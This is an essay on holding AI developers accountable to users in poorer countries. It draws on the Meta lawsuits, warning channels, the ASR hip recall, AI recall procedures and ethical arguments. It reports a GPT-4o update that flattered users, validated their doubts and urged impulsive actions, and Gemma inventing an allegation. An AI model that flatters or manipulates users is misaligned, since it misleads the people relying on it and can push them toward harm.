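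The High Court ruled that Kenya's courts could hear the Ethiopian case largely because Meta's contractor, Sama, had moderators in Nairobi. Sama stopped that work in March 2023. A company that reviews African content from another continent may be harder to sue in Africa, so it has a reason to keep its reviewers far from the people they protect. A ministry or clinic network can reduce that incentive in its purchase contract by requiring the developer to let people who are harmed sue in local courts and to name a local agent who accepts legal papers.

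### Faster results in the United States and Nigeria

In August 2026 Meta settled claims by 51 American state and territory attorneys general (Axios, 2026) that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children. Meta will pay $11.66 billion, plus $75 million towards the states' costs, and may pay another $5.02 billion depending on later conditions (Clyde & Co, *Meta's Multi-State Social Media Addiction Settlement*, 2026). The total could reach nearly $17 billion, payable over ten years (Fortune, 2026).

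| Case | Filed | Stage reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian posts, Nairobi | December 2022 | Dispute over jurisdiction; no trial | 3 years 11 months to the November 2026 hearing |
| Children's use, United States | October 2023 | Settlement as the trial began | 2 years 10 months |
| Advertising profiles, Lagos | January 2026 | Judgment, open to appeal | 254 days |

The American case differed mainly in reaching a trial, at which Meta could have lost far more than it agreed to pay. It wasn't especially quick. Attorneys general also have investigators, budgets and legal powers that a bereaved son doesn't. The settlement changes Meta's products only in the United States, where under-18s will get a default limit of two hours a day (الكرمي, 2026, *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world*).

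The Lagos case suggests that a poorer country's courts can be fast when the claim is narrow. A Nigerian non-profit and five individuals complained that Meta had profiled them for advertising without a lawful basis. Meta cited its terms of service in its defence, as it had in Kenya. On 25 September 2026 the judge rejected that defence, ordered Meta to stop the unlawful processing, and gave it eight weeks to show that its Nigerian operations complied with the country's 2023 data protection law. Rijo (2026), in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*, notes that the claimants had asked for $200 million, so they received 0.05% of their claim.

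The judge could rely mostly on a recent statute and Meta's own policies, but the Nairobi judges would have to decide whether an algorithm in California contributed to a killing in Ethiopia, which is far harder to prove.

Nigeria's consumer protection commission also won a much larger sum from Meta, which it fined $220 million in July 2024 over its handling of users' data. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The investigation had taken more than three years, so even a regulator with a strong case can be slow.

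A deployer can learn more from these cases about compensation than about prevention. Even 254 days is far too long to wait when posts are calling for a man's death or a chatbot is recommending double doses, and only the company running the system can act within hours.

### What to do when a warning arrives

The person in the country who takes complaints can also take warnings, but needs a deputy for nights and holidays. Rio reports in *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* that warnings in Myanmar went by email and messaging apps to policy staff who didn't know the language, had no power to act and worked outside local office hours. A clinic network that can't staff a desk around the clock in five languages can pay one speaker of each language to be on call.

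Anyone should be able to send a warning, including the deployer's own staff and contractors. Facebook's contract reviewers in Asia typically agreed not to reveal that Facebook was their client. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued in 2022, and lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court to stop him speaking to the press. A contract for reviewing an AI system's conversations should state that workers may report a danger to the regulator or the funder without asking their employer.

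Governments need the same channel as everyone else to report problems, but no right to have their requests granted. In 2014, Facebook gave Myanmar's officials a way to report false news by email, and three years later the same state's army was driving out the Rohingya. A ministry that buys a chatbot may report accurate answers as dangerous because they embarrass it.

People should be able to send warnings in any language the system uses, and to attach a voice message or screenshot. Whoever receives a warning should have it translated and keep the original. If the deployer can't find anyone to read warnings in a language, it shouldn't offer the system in that language.

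No study shows how soon someone should have to answer a warning, but these time limits are reasonable starting points for a clinic chatbot or a credit model.

| Warning | First answer from a person | Temporary restriction | Result sent to the person who warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 1 hour | The same day, before anyone knows the cause | 3 days |
| A serious fault may be recurring, such as double doses | The same day | Within 24 hours, unless tests find nothing | 1 week |
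| Harm builds up slowly, such as unfair refusals of credit | 3 working days | Once a sample of cases confirms it | 1 month |

An automatic acknowledgement doesn't count as an answer. Under limits like these, Abrham Meareg would have heard from a person on the first day, nearly three weeks before the killing.

The person who receives a warning, or a clinician or engineer on call, should be able to switch off one of the system's functions or languages for 48 hours without permission from headquarters. Extending the restriction or lifting it early should require approval from a second person who isn't responsible for growth or government relations.

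It is often right to restrict a function before anyone has confirmed the fault. Suppose the clinic chatbot answers 200 questions a day about infants' doses in one language, and a nurse reports a double dose. The clinic network thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the error recurs and that, if it does, it affects a tenth of answers. The expected number of parents told to give a double dose is then 4 a day, or 84 if a committee takes three weeks to meet.

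Checking is quick by comparison. Two speakers of the language can ask the chatbot the nurse's question 30 times in an afternoon. If a tenth of its answers are wrong, they have a 96% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. Meanwhile, the chatbot can send dose questions to a nurse's phone line. At three minutes a call, 200 calls take ten hours of nurses' time, a modest amount for one day.

Restricting a service can do more harm when people rely on it in an emergency. When Myanmar's government blocked Facebook in 2014, it also cut off people who wanted to learn where the riots were. In Ethiopia, where the press barely covered the war zones, people used Facebook to find out what was happening. A deployer should therefore list in advance the smallest restrictions it can apply, such as limits on one type of question, one language or one group of accounts, and switch the whole system off only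 as a last resort.

Some warnings will be mistaken or malicious. Rivals can organise many reports against a person or service, so the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. The recipient should look at the evidence in each one. Keeping any restriction short limits the damage if the warning is false.

**What to record.** The log entry should contain the warning in its original words, when it arrived, who read it, what they tested and what they decided. It should also say who made the decision and why, especially if they decided to do nothing. Much of what Reuters learned about Myanmar came from emails and chat messages between outsiders and Facebook staff. People harmed by an AI system will seldom have such records, so the funder or a local university should hold a copy of the log that the deployer can't edit. Names and medical details can be kept in a separate file with tighter access.

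The recipient then tells the person who gave the warning what happened. If that person disagrees with the decision, they need someone else to appeal to, and the log should record how often appeals succeed.

### Signs that warnings are going nowhere

A funder can spot trouble by asking three or four people who have given warnings what happened next. Both Facebook cases suggest what to listen for:

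- They have met staff from public policy, communications or partnerships, but never anyone who can change the product.
- They had to translate their evidence into English.
- The company fixes the examples they send and leaves the cause alone. Rio writes that policy staff in Myanmar handled appeals case by case and had neither the training nor the authority to deal with flaws in the product.
- The same few volunteers find most of the failures, and nobody pays them.
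- A report fails because the sender pressed the wrong button.
- The company won't say how many reviewers it has for the language. A Facebook official told Reuters that the number of its Burmese speakers was "impossible to know".

Friendly meetings aren't evidence that the system works. Facebook's staff listened to at least two presentations about Myanmar and joined the activists' private group, and Madden's organisation was in touch with the company dozens of times, but the outsiders couldn't see whether a warning had led to a decision. With a log that named a decision-maker, they would have known within a week.

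A funder can test this channel the same way as the complaints line, by timing how long an invented warning takes to reach someone who could switch the function off.

### Warnings about AI assistants

Outsiders could search Facebook and find a thousand hateful posts, but they can't search other people's conversations with a chatbot. Warnings about AI assistants will therefore come mostly from people who test them or see their effects in a clinic, a court or a conflict. These people will often have only a handful of examples.

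In July 2026 a report described how Boko Haram, the jihadist group whose insurgency began in north-eastern Nigeria, used chatbots. Outsiders revealed this failure. A developer can't treat such a report like a complaint about a wrong answer, because the users got what they wanted and have no reason to complain. The people at risk may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

If a Nigerian researcher finds similar evidence next year, it should go to the developer's staff who investigate misuse. Sending it to the public-policy team instead would repeat the mistake made in Myanmar. The investigators need someone who reads Hausa or Kanuri, two of the region's main languages, and knows the local slang. The researcher should be able to send sensitive details privately, because publishing them could help other armed groups.

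Unlike the researcher, the developer can search its own records. A few examples may be enough for it to find the accounts involved and similar ones the researcher never saw. It can then suspend them and test whether the same requests succeed in other languages, where safeguards may be weaker. It should also warn other developers, because a group that loses one chatbot will probably try another. If the group runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the developer can't stop it, so the warning has to go to local authorities and whoever is in danger.

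Restricting too much would hurt the people the measure is meant to protect. Blocking every question that mentions Boko Haram would shut out journalists, aid workers and families trying to find out whether a road is safe. Blocking a whole region would mostly cut off people outside the group. Suspending individual accounts does less damage, but it takes more work and requires reading some private conversations. The developer should limit who reads them and record why each search was necessary.

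A good reply to the researcher would arrive within a day and name the person handling the case. A follow-up would state roughly how many accounts the developer found, what it changed and whether the fault existed in other languages. The developer needn't reveal how it detects misuse. If it doesn't reply, the researcher needs someone else to report to. Nigeria has a data protection law and a consumer regulator that has already fined one American technology company, but neither was designed for judging whether a chatbot is helping an armed group. In countries without even these protections, a funder that pays for deployments of the same model may have the most influence over the developer, and could agree to receive any warning left unanswered for a week.

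## Withdrawing a faulty system in every country, with the lessons of medical devices

Switching off a chatbot's dosing answers protects the next parent who asks, but not the parent who wrote down a wrong dose last week. Medical device makers have a harder version of this problem because some of their faulty products are already implanted in people. They respond with a recall, in which they withdraw or correct a product already in use and tell the people who have it.

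### How a recall works

A recall starts with a signal, such as a rise in repeat operations among people with one model of artificial hip. The manufacturer and the regulator investigate whether the device, the surgeons or the choice of patients explains it. If they blame the device, the manufacturer sends a notice to hospitals and doctors, who search their records for patients who have it. Some of these patients need only a check-up or a change to the device's settings, while others need an operation to remove it. Compensation comes last, often after a lawsuit.

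A failure at any step weakens all the later ones. A hospital that has lost its records can't act on even the clearest notice, and a patient who never hears of the fault won't claim compensation for it.

### How two registries exposed the ASR hip

The ASR (articular surface replacement) was an artificial hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. One version capped the top of the thighbone with metal, and the other, the ASR XL, replaced it. In both, metal rubbed against metal and shed particles of cobalt and chromium, which could destroy the surrounding bone and muscle. Many patients needed a second operation, called a revision, to replace the implant.

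Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), accepted the ASR after a British certification body evaluated it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, a chapter of a 2011 Senate inquiry report. Australian rules didn't require clinical evidence for that device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration wanted a clinical trial of the capping version and never approved it, but it cleared the ASR XL.

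Surgeons in Australia tell a national registry about every artificial hip they implant and every revision they perform. The registry can therefore calculate a failure rate for each model, which a complaints office can't do. The registry calls a model an outlier if its revision rate is at least twice that of comparable models and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
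| 2006 | Australia's registry reports a raised revision rate for the capping version, still below the outlier threshold |
| September 2007 | The registry tells the TGA that this version is an outlier; the company proposes training surgeons |
| May 2008 | The TGA's expert group endorses the training |
| September 2008 | The registry reports that the ASR XL is an outlier too |
| December 2009 | The expert group agrees that the ASR should leave the market, and DePuy withdraws it in Australia |
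| March 2010 | DePuy warns health professionals abroad that revisions are more common than expected |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide |
| December 2013 | India's regulator issues its alert |

The withdrawal in Australia came 27 months after the registry first identified the ASR as an outlier. Some of that delay was defensible, because a registry shows that a model fails more often but not why, and the experts thought surgeons might be struggling with a difficult technique. By the time of the inquiry, the registry had flagged 76 joint implants, and the TGA had removed only 15 of them from the market.

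The rest of the delay is harder to defend. The TGA asked the registry to resend its 2007 data in February 2008, and the expert group looked at it that May. Many surgeons didn't want the training. The group then didn't meet for almost 18 months while the TGA reviewed its own procedures, and the second outlier report arrived during that gap.

England and Wales also had a registry, whose 2009 report showed that 7.5% of patients with the capping version had needed a revision within three years, more than twice the national benchmark of about 1% a year. Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce (2014), in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, note that until the recall, official notices about the ASR itself only gave advice on how to position it. The British regulator's alert of April 2010 covered all metal-on-metal hips and didn't single out the ASR.

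Newer figures from the same registry led to the worldwide recall in late August 2010 (published accounts give the 24th, 26th or 31st). *Recall of medical devices* (2010), from Singapore's regulator, HSA, reports that 12% of patients with the capping version and 13% of those with the ASR XL had needed a revision within five years, compared with 2.9% of all hip patients. By the time of the recall, about 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR, including some 5,500 in Australia and 10,000 in Britain.

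The failures also accelerated with time. The Australian registry's 2010 report gave a failure rate for the ASR XL of 7.8% at five years. *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011), by the registry's director, gave 13.6% at six years. According to Wienroth and colleagues, DePuy has never accepted that the implant was defective.

Johnson & Johnson sent Australia's regulator, the TGA, only 69 reports of early revision surgeries before the Australian withdrawal, and 332 more by March 2011. A regulator relying only on the manufacturer's reports would have thought the problem was small for years.

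### What Australian patients heard

Henrik Malchau, a surgeon who has helped set up several registries, praised Australia's because "they could go back and find all the patients". But patients told the Senate that nobody had found them. One woman received her ASR in November 2008, 14 months after the registry's first outlier report, and developed symptoms that several doctors couldn't explain. She learned about metal poisoning from a television programme and arranged her own blood test. Robert Lugton's surgeon told him in June 2010 that the implant had left the market six months earlier, but Lugton had to look up the symptoms on the internet.

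The TGA had no list of patients and left surgeons to inform them. The Australian Orthopaedic Association told the inquiry that surgeons were the ideal people to do this, and that other routes would promote "patient, media and legal mischief and misinformation". Surgeons can explain an individual's risk better than a newspaper can. But the evidence to the Senate shows that some of them delayed telling patients or played down the problem, so patients needed a direct notice as well.

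Registries seem to be worth their cost even without this step. *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* (Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Australia's registry cost AU$42 million up to 2022 and produced AU$434 million in benefits. Only about 5% of the benefit came from recalled implants. Most came from patients avoiding revision surgery and having better health as a result. The estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without a registry, and two of the researchers work for the registry, but even a much smaller benefit would justify the cost.

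Compensation took longer than the recall. Johnson & Johnson hired a claims company to reimburse patients' medical costs and had paid AU$21 million by the time of the inquiry. A class action that began in February 2011 ended in a AU$250 million settlement in June 2016.

### The same hip in India

Vijay Vojhala, who sold hospital equipment in Mumbai, received an ASR in 2008. In late 2011 a surgeon he knew told him at a trade conference that the company had recalled the device more than a year earlier. *Hidden dangers*, part of an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, quotes him as saying, "I was part of the medical industry, and I didn't even know about this."

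India's regulator published its alert on 9 December 2013, according to ICIJ's *Recall Or Safety Alert for ASR XL Acetabular System*. That was more than three years after the worldwide recall and exactly four years after Australia's expert group had agreed that the implant should be withdrawn. Johnson & Johnson says it notified the Indian authorities immediately in 2010, that privacy laws stopped it from contacting patients itself, and that it advertised the recall and hired outside firms to help surgeons reach patients. Scroll.in reported that an Indian expert committee found the company had not told the regulator how many patients had the implant or how many had been harmed.

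About 4,700 people in India had received an ASR. By the time the committee reported, more than 3,600 of them were untraceable, 254 had undergone revision surgery and four had died, according to The Wire's *Johnson & Johnson Under Fire for Hiding Key Facts*. The report doesn't establish that the implants caused those deaths.

The figure of 254 revisions looks far too low. If Indian patients had needed revisions as often as Australians with the ASR XL, there would have been about 640 within six years. The 254 revisions equal 23% of the roughly 1,100 patients who had been traced. Patients in pain are easier to find than those who feel well, so the rate is probably lower among the other 3,600, but some of them presumably have a failing hip that nobody has connected to the recall.

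The process of compensating them began eight years after the recall:

- In January 2018 the committee recommended at least 2 million rupees (about $28,000) for each patient. The regulator issued a public notice to patients that September, as the dates in CDSCO's *ASR Committee* show.
- A formula adopted in November 2018 offered between 3 million and 12.3 million rupees, depending on age and disability. India's Supreme Court accepted it, but Johnson & Johnson challenged it in the Delhi High Court.
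- In May 2019 the company agreed to pay 2.5 million rupees (about $35,000) to each of 67 patients, out of 289 who had applied, according to Singh (2019), in *Johnson & Johnson agrees to pay Rs 25 lakh each*.
- In December 2024 the health ministry appointed new members to the panel that sets the amounts (Nasim (2024), in *Health Ministry Reconstitutes Expert Panel for J&J ASR Hip Implant Compensation*), so the work was still unfinished 14 years after the recall.

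In the United States, the company had offered about $2.47 billion to around 8,000 claimants in 2013, or roughly $309,000 each. Differences in courts and medical costs between the two countries explain part of the ninefold gap.

Delay also weakened patients' claims. Under the rules in the *Report of the Expert Committee* (2018) from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, patients whose first operation was more than ten years earlier qualified only if they had symptoms. Someone who received an ASR in 2007 had passed that limit before the government adopted the formula.

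### Notices in some countries and not in others

India's experience was an extreme case of a common problem. For the Implant Files, ICIJ and 58 news organisations in 36 countries collected recalls and safety notices for medical devices. They found that fewer than 20% of countries published such notices online, and that months or years could pass between the first country's recall and the last (ICIJ, 2018). Mexico's regulators had shared two notices in their history, while the American regulator had published more than 26,000 in a decade.

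A notice may cover anything from a new label to an urgent operation, so those totals don't show that American devices are worse. Comparing how one device was handled in different countries is more informative. In 2015 and 2016 the manufacturer Biomet sent safety alerts about one of its metal hips to health workers in Australia, Britain and other parts of Western Europe, but not in the United States or Canada. Andrew Chappell, a biology professor in Missouri who had one of the hips, learned more than two years later that it had damaged his bones, and his thighbone snapped during surgery. The American regulator told ICIJ that it hadn't required a recall because it had posted a general warning about metal hips in 2011.

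Companies can also withdraw a product without calling it a safety matter. Bayer stopped selling Essure, a contraceptive implant, everywhere but the United States in 2017, and there at the end of 2018. Bayer said its reasons were commercial, so a patient searching a database of safety notices would have found little about the withdrawal.

AdvaMed, the manufacturers' trade association, disputed that companies struggle to reach patients. It told ICIJ that high-risk devices, especially those that keep people alive, have tracking procedures for reaching them. ICIJ's *Medical Devices Harm Patients Worldwide As Governments Fail On Safety* also records AdvaMed's argument that compulsory human trials wouldn't prevent all harm. That is right, since some faults appear only after years of use. The claim about tracking may hold for particular devices in the United States, but it doesn't fit the Indian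 figures. Even Aetna, a large American insurer, said it couldn't identify which of its members had a recalled implant.

### Relying on another country's regulator

A regulator with three device specialists can't examine every pacemaker and scanner itself. Under regulatory reliance, it instead uses another regulator's assessments, inspections or decisions, while remaining responsible for the result. Patients get new products sooner, and the specialists have more time for work only they can do, such as following up local complaints.

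In July 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) published an interim list of 12 device regulators that others can use in this way. It includes the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European network. DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices* (2026) describes them as having demonstrated established performance. But according to the notes in WHO (2026), WHO built the list from regulators that its own product-approval programme already recognised and from the management committee of an international regulators' forum. It didn't examine each one afresh, though full evaluations will follow. The same document leaves responsibility for any decision with whoever uses the list.

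The ASR hip implant shows the limits of trusting another country's approval. Australia relied on a British assessment made under European rules, and all three authorities are on WHO's list today. If the first assessment lacks clinical evidence, so does every approval that relies on it.

An approval also gives little evidence of how a device will perform in patients who differ from those the first regulator had in mind. According to HSA, the ASR failed most often in women and in people who needed a small size. A country where most patients needed small sizes would have seen more failures than the countries that approved it, even if all the paperwork was correct. For an AI system, the equivalent differences are in language, disease rates and local medicines.

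Relying on a foreign approval also doesn't help a regulator trace users after sale. WHO's survey of African regulators found that most lacked complete monitoring after sale, and another country's regulator has no list of their patients. By December 2010, Singapore had 319 ASR implants and one reported revision, which had a different cause. Finding the fault in so few patients would have taken years, so HSA relied on the English and Welsh data instead. That is probably the best use of reliance. A regulator can adopt a rule that it will start its own review within a week of a withdrawal in any of the 12 jurisdictions. Under such a rule, India would have examined the ASR in December 2009.

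For most AI systems there is no foreign approval to rely on, because no regulator on the list has assessed them. When a regulator has assessed a system, the developer may since have replaced the version it assessed.

### What an AI recall involves

Removing a hip implant takes hours of surgery, but a developer can replace a model on its own servers for every user at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had reached all users by Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

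The rollback was far faster than any device recall and covered every country where people used ChatGPT, but the notice to users was much weaker. OpenAI published two explanations on its website, and its chief executive posted on X. Neither explanation mentions a message to people who had used the faulty version or gives their number in any country. Users who didn't follow technology news may have noticed only that the chatbot's tone had changed twice in a week.

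ChatGPT had roughly half a billion weekly users at the time. Most needed no warning, but a few may have quit a job or stopped a medicine with its encouragement. OpenAI could have shown a short message, in each user's language, to everyone who had used the model on those days.

Changing the developer's own app doesn't necessarily change the products that other organisations have built on its models. A clinic network can often choose a dated version of a model and keep it for months, which is sensible because it can test each new version before switching. But a known fault then stays in the network's product until somebody there acts.

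Open-weight models are the hardest to withdraw. In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after the American senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded it still had their copy. Google had no way to delete those copies and no complete list of who held them.

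| | Model on the developer's servers | Deployer's product on a fixed version | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the fault | The developer replaces the model for everyone | Each deployer switches and repeats its tests | Each holder has to replace its copy, and nobody can force it to |
| Finding the users | The developer has accounts and perhaps conversations | The deployer has them, if it kept records | There may be no list at all |
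| Correcting past answers | A message in the app | Texts and calls from the deployer | Posters, radio and local health workers |

In an AI recall, past answers are the part most like an implant. If the clinic chatbot gave 200 answers a day about infants for 90 days and doubled the dose in a tenth of them, the network would have 18,000 answers to check, 1,800 of them wrong. At a minute each, checking them would take 300 hours, or about a week for eight people. The network shouldn't wait until then to text everyone who asked, telling them to check with a nurse before relying on an earlier answer. It can then phone the parents who got a wrong one.

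Suppose each of the 1,800 wrong answers went to a different parent. If the network has a working phone number for 80% of these parents, and 60% of those it calls pick up, it will reach 864. The other 936 will have to learn of the error from a nurse, a poster or the radio.

Costs rise quickly if the network doesn't know when the fault began, because it would then have to check a whole year's 73,000 answers. With a credit model, telling people about the fault isn't enough, because a trader the faulty version rejected needs a new decision.

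### A procedure for withdrawing an AI system

The deployer has to prepare most of this before launch, because it can't recreate missing records afterwards.

**1. Recording every version.** The record of each conversation or decision should include the date, the language and an exact label for the model. The label should cover the deployer's instructions to the model and any documents the model consults, since either can cause a fault. ICIJ had to match devices by hand because the same device could have different names in different countries. Investigators should still have access to the faulty version after it is withdrawn from the public, so that they can work out which questions it got wrong. Australia's experts made a similar exception for some ASR parts, which surgeons needed for revision operations.

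**2. The developer keeps a register of deployers, and deployers keep a way to reach users.** The developer lists each organisation that uses its model, the versions it runs, the countries and languages it serves, and a contact who can be reached at night. People who download an open-weight model can sign up for safety notices, though many won't. Deployers keep the list of users. The device makers Johnson & Johnson and Abbott both cited privacy laws as a reason they couldn't contact patients directly, so a deployer should ask for permission to send safety messages when people first use the system. Consultants told ICIJ that hospitals lose track of whole groups of patients when they close or reorganise, so a second organisation, such as the funder or a university, should hold an encrypted copy of the user list.

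**3. People should be able to act on the notice.** It should give the dates and the kind of question affected, what to do now, and a free number to call. A parent couldn't act on "We have improved the accuracy of our dosing guidance." Translators can prepare templates in every language the system uses, with blanks for the details, and a few local parents can check that the templates are clear. People who can't read need a voice call or a radio announcement.

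**4. The developer notifies every country on the same day.** It sends one notice to all deployers and regulators on the register, including those in countries that don't require it. The notice names the countries where the faulty version was in use, so a ministry can see whether its own is listed. If publishing the fault would help criminals exploit it, the developer can repair its hosted model first and hold back the technical details. It shouldn't withhold the warning from a country because the regulator there hasn't asked for it. A company that withdraws a version for commercial reasons should also state whether it knew of any safety fault.

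**5. Checking that the correction arrived.** A count of messages sent doesn't show that anyone understood them. Local testers put the original question to every deployer's product about 30 times. Callers then phone 60 randomly chosen affected users for each language and ask what the notice told them to do. If all 60 know, the share who missed it is probably below 5%, by the 3/n rule. If 20 don't, the deployer sends the notice again by another route and phones a new sample. People who don't answer count as not reached, because leaving them out would exclude people like the 3,600 missing patients in India from the calculation.

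## What developers owe

Few countries legally require developers to warn foreign users about a fault or to look for faults in those users' languages. A developer that does this work has to pay for it and can be undercut on price by competitors that don't. There are four arguments that developers owe this work regardless of local law. They start from different premises and sometimes lead to different conclusions about who should act.

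### Equal care

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Exporting Hazards* (1981) that a person's claim to protection doesn't depend on the strength of their government. His example was asbestos, whose fibres cause cancer. According to Multinational Monitor (1978), the Pennsylvania firm Amatex closed a six-year-old yarn mill in its home state in 1973. It already had a plant in Agua Prieta, a Mexican town on the Arizona border. According to Shrader-Frechette's *Third-World Risks and the Isolationist Strategy* (1991), Amatex's Mexican workers had no respirators and no information about the danger, and nobody measured the dust.

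As she presents it, Shue's reasoning has three steps:

1. No institution has a right to inflict serious harm on people to keep its production costs down.
2. A poor country can't reasonably set strict standards alone, because it competes with other poor countries for foreign investment.
3. The lack of a local rule therefore doesn't excuse the company, which has to use the safer technology on its own initiative.

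Shue also argued that the harm to the asbestos workers was so serious because it was physical, life-threatening, irreversible and very likely. It was also avoidably undetectable, because the workers were too poor to get proper medical examinations, and avoidably unpredictable, because the employer might have information that the workers lacked. A parent who relies on a chatbot's dosing advice faces similar obstacles to detecting and predicting harm.

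But a chatbot is rarely "very likely" to harm any one user, and Shrader-Frechette criticises Shue's argument on this ground. If every added risk counted as inflicting harm, nobody could run a power station or a chatbot. American regulators typically didn't require safer technology unless the added risk to the public exceeded a one-in-a-million chance of death per year.

A more modest version of equal care avoids this problem. It requires a developer to be willing to spend as much to prevent a serious injury in Kano as in California. Suppose the developer would spend up to $50,000 per injury in its home market, and that reviewing conversations in a new language costs $200,000 a year and prevents one serious injury a year for every 100,000 users. With 2 million users, the review prevents 20 injuries a year at $10,000 each, so the developer owes users the review. With 20,000 users, it prevents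 one injury every five years, at a cost of $1 million. The developer then owes those users something cheaper, such as refusing dosing questions in that language.

One objection is that higher costs drive suppliers away and leave people worse off. Defenders of pesticide exports similarly argued that hungry countries needed cheap chemicals. Shrader-Frechette replies that no benefit can justify violating a person's basic right to physical security, and that the benefits were exaggerated. Between 50% and 70% of the pesticides applied in poor countries were used on export crops, so the farm workers exposed to them rarely ate the food.

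Her appeal to security is less convincing for medical AI, because a patient who doesn't get a useful tool may also die. Her question about who benefits is more useful. A clinic patient bears the tool's risk but also benefits from it, but when a credit model wrongly rejects a market trader, the trader bears the risk and the lender takes most of the gain.

The cost of reading conversations also matters less for widely used languages. At $10 an hour, reading 30,000 of them costs $5,000. Spread over a million conversations a month, that is half a cent each, compared with the 4 cents per patient that the model cost in the Kenyan trial. For a language with 50,000 conversations a month, it would be 10 cents each, which might make a developer leave.

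### When both sides gain

A developer might answer that nobody has to use its product and that most users benefit. Ethicists disagree about whether that is enough. *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb* (Hughes, 2018) cites Powell and Zwolinski as holding that informed consent makes dangerous work ethical, while others also require fair hazard pay. Shrader-Frechette doubts that consent is usually informed or free, because the people who most need a risky job have the fewest alternatives.

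The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be wrong even if both sides agree to it and gain from it, because one side may use the other's weak position to take an unfair share. But he took seriously the objection that if a company does nothing wrong by staying out of a country, it is hard to see how it does something worse by offering people there a deal that improves their lives. He also treated whether a deal is unfair and whether anyone should forbid it as separate questions, since a ban can leave the weaker side with nothing.

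For AI, the puzzle depends on the product leaving people better off. If nobody has tested the product in a language, neither the developer nor the user knows whether it does. The developer has to look for failures before it can use mutual benefit as a defence. Even if users gain overall, the developer can still choose whether to monitor the tool. When monitoring costs half a cent a conversation, the developer's freedom not to offer the tool at all is a poor reason to offer it without monitoring.

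Wertheimer's point about bans still applies. A regulator who finds that a chatbot's users get too little protection should usually demand more protection before blocking the chatbot.

### Control

A developer that hosts a model can sample conversations that no local institution can see. The argument from control turns this ability into a duty:

1. Some failures will injure people who don't recognise them, and local institutions will miss most of these injuries.
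2. The developer can find many of the failures, and often nobody else can.
3. Looking costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.
4. Anyone who alone can prevent serious harm at little cost ought to do so.

Shrader-Frechette uses a similar principle, which she calls "responsibility through ability", to argue that citizens of rich countries should help people whom hazardous exports endanger. The political theorist James Fishkin warned that many small duties to help can add up to an impossible burden. She accepts that these duties have a limit, but denies that it excuses people from small sacrifices that would do great good. A developer's burden is easier to limit than a citizen's because it covers only the developer's own product.

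A developer could escape the duty by making itself unable to detect failures, for instance by deleting every conversation immediately. Equal care helps here because the developer could have kept those failures detectable. Deleting conversations to protect patients' privacy is acceptable if the deployer keeps and reviews its own copies.

Another objection is that careful companies will lose business to careless ones. If a developer limits its chatbot, users may switch to a rival or an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Shrader-Frechette takes a version of this objection seriously, because a firm that is the only one to adopt safer technology may go bankrupt, and morality doesn't normally require heroism. She concludes that governments have to set the same rules for all competitors.

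The history of asbestos partly supports the objection. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* (Castleman, 2016) recounts that after a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, leading corporations announced uniform worldwide standards of worker and environmental protection. By 2015 the multinationals had left the asbestos industry, whatever their reasons, but national companies were running it and the hazard remained.

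This is a good reason for a careful developer to stay in a country, but the developer should still look for failures. Sampling conversations doesn't drive users to a rival, because the product they see stays the same. Refusing to answer dosing questions might, so the developer should refer people to a nurse's phone line or a printed dose card where it can.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) in June of that year. They create no new obligations in international law, but they give the most widely recognised account of what companies owe people in countries that protect them badly. The reasoning is roughly this:

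1. People have internationally recognised human rights wherever they live.
2. States have to protect those rights, but people keep them when a state fails to.
3. Companies can violate these rights themselves.
4. Companies therefore have to respect them everywhere, even where the law demands less.

Under Principle 11, this responsibility exists "independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations. A company can't offset a violation by doing good elsewhere, so giving a clinic programme free credits wouldn't make up for ignoring failures in a consumer app.

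What a company has to do depends on its part in the harm.

| The company's part | An AI example | What the Principles ask of it |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A developer's own app gives a parent double the correct dose | Stop the harm and help provide a remedy |
| It contributes | A clinic chatbot fails partly because of the model and partly because of the clinic's instructions | Stop its own part, use its influence over the others, and help provide a remedy |
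| It has only a business link to the harm | A lender uses a model to write threats to debtors, against the developer's rules | Use its influence and consider ending the relationship, though it need not provide the remedy itself |

Under the Principles, a company's activities include its omissions, so a developer that never checked how its system worked in a language it advertised may have contributed to the harm. The developer has an obvious reason to describe itself as merely linked to that harm. The Principles predate chatbots and don't specify how much checking is enough. Under them, companies should still check continuously for harm to people, consult those affected, and deal first with harm that is most severe or that delay would make irreversible.

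Shrader-Frechette argues against Shue that protecting citizens is the state's job. She argues that citizens pay taxes and owe their country loyalty in exchange for protection, but have no comparable contract with a foreign company. She also fears that if companies had the main responsibility for safety, governments would have no mandate to correct them.

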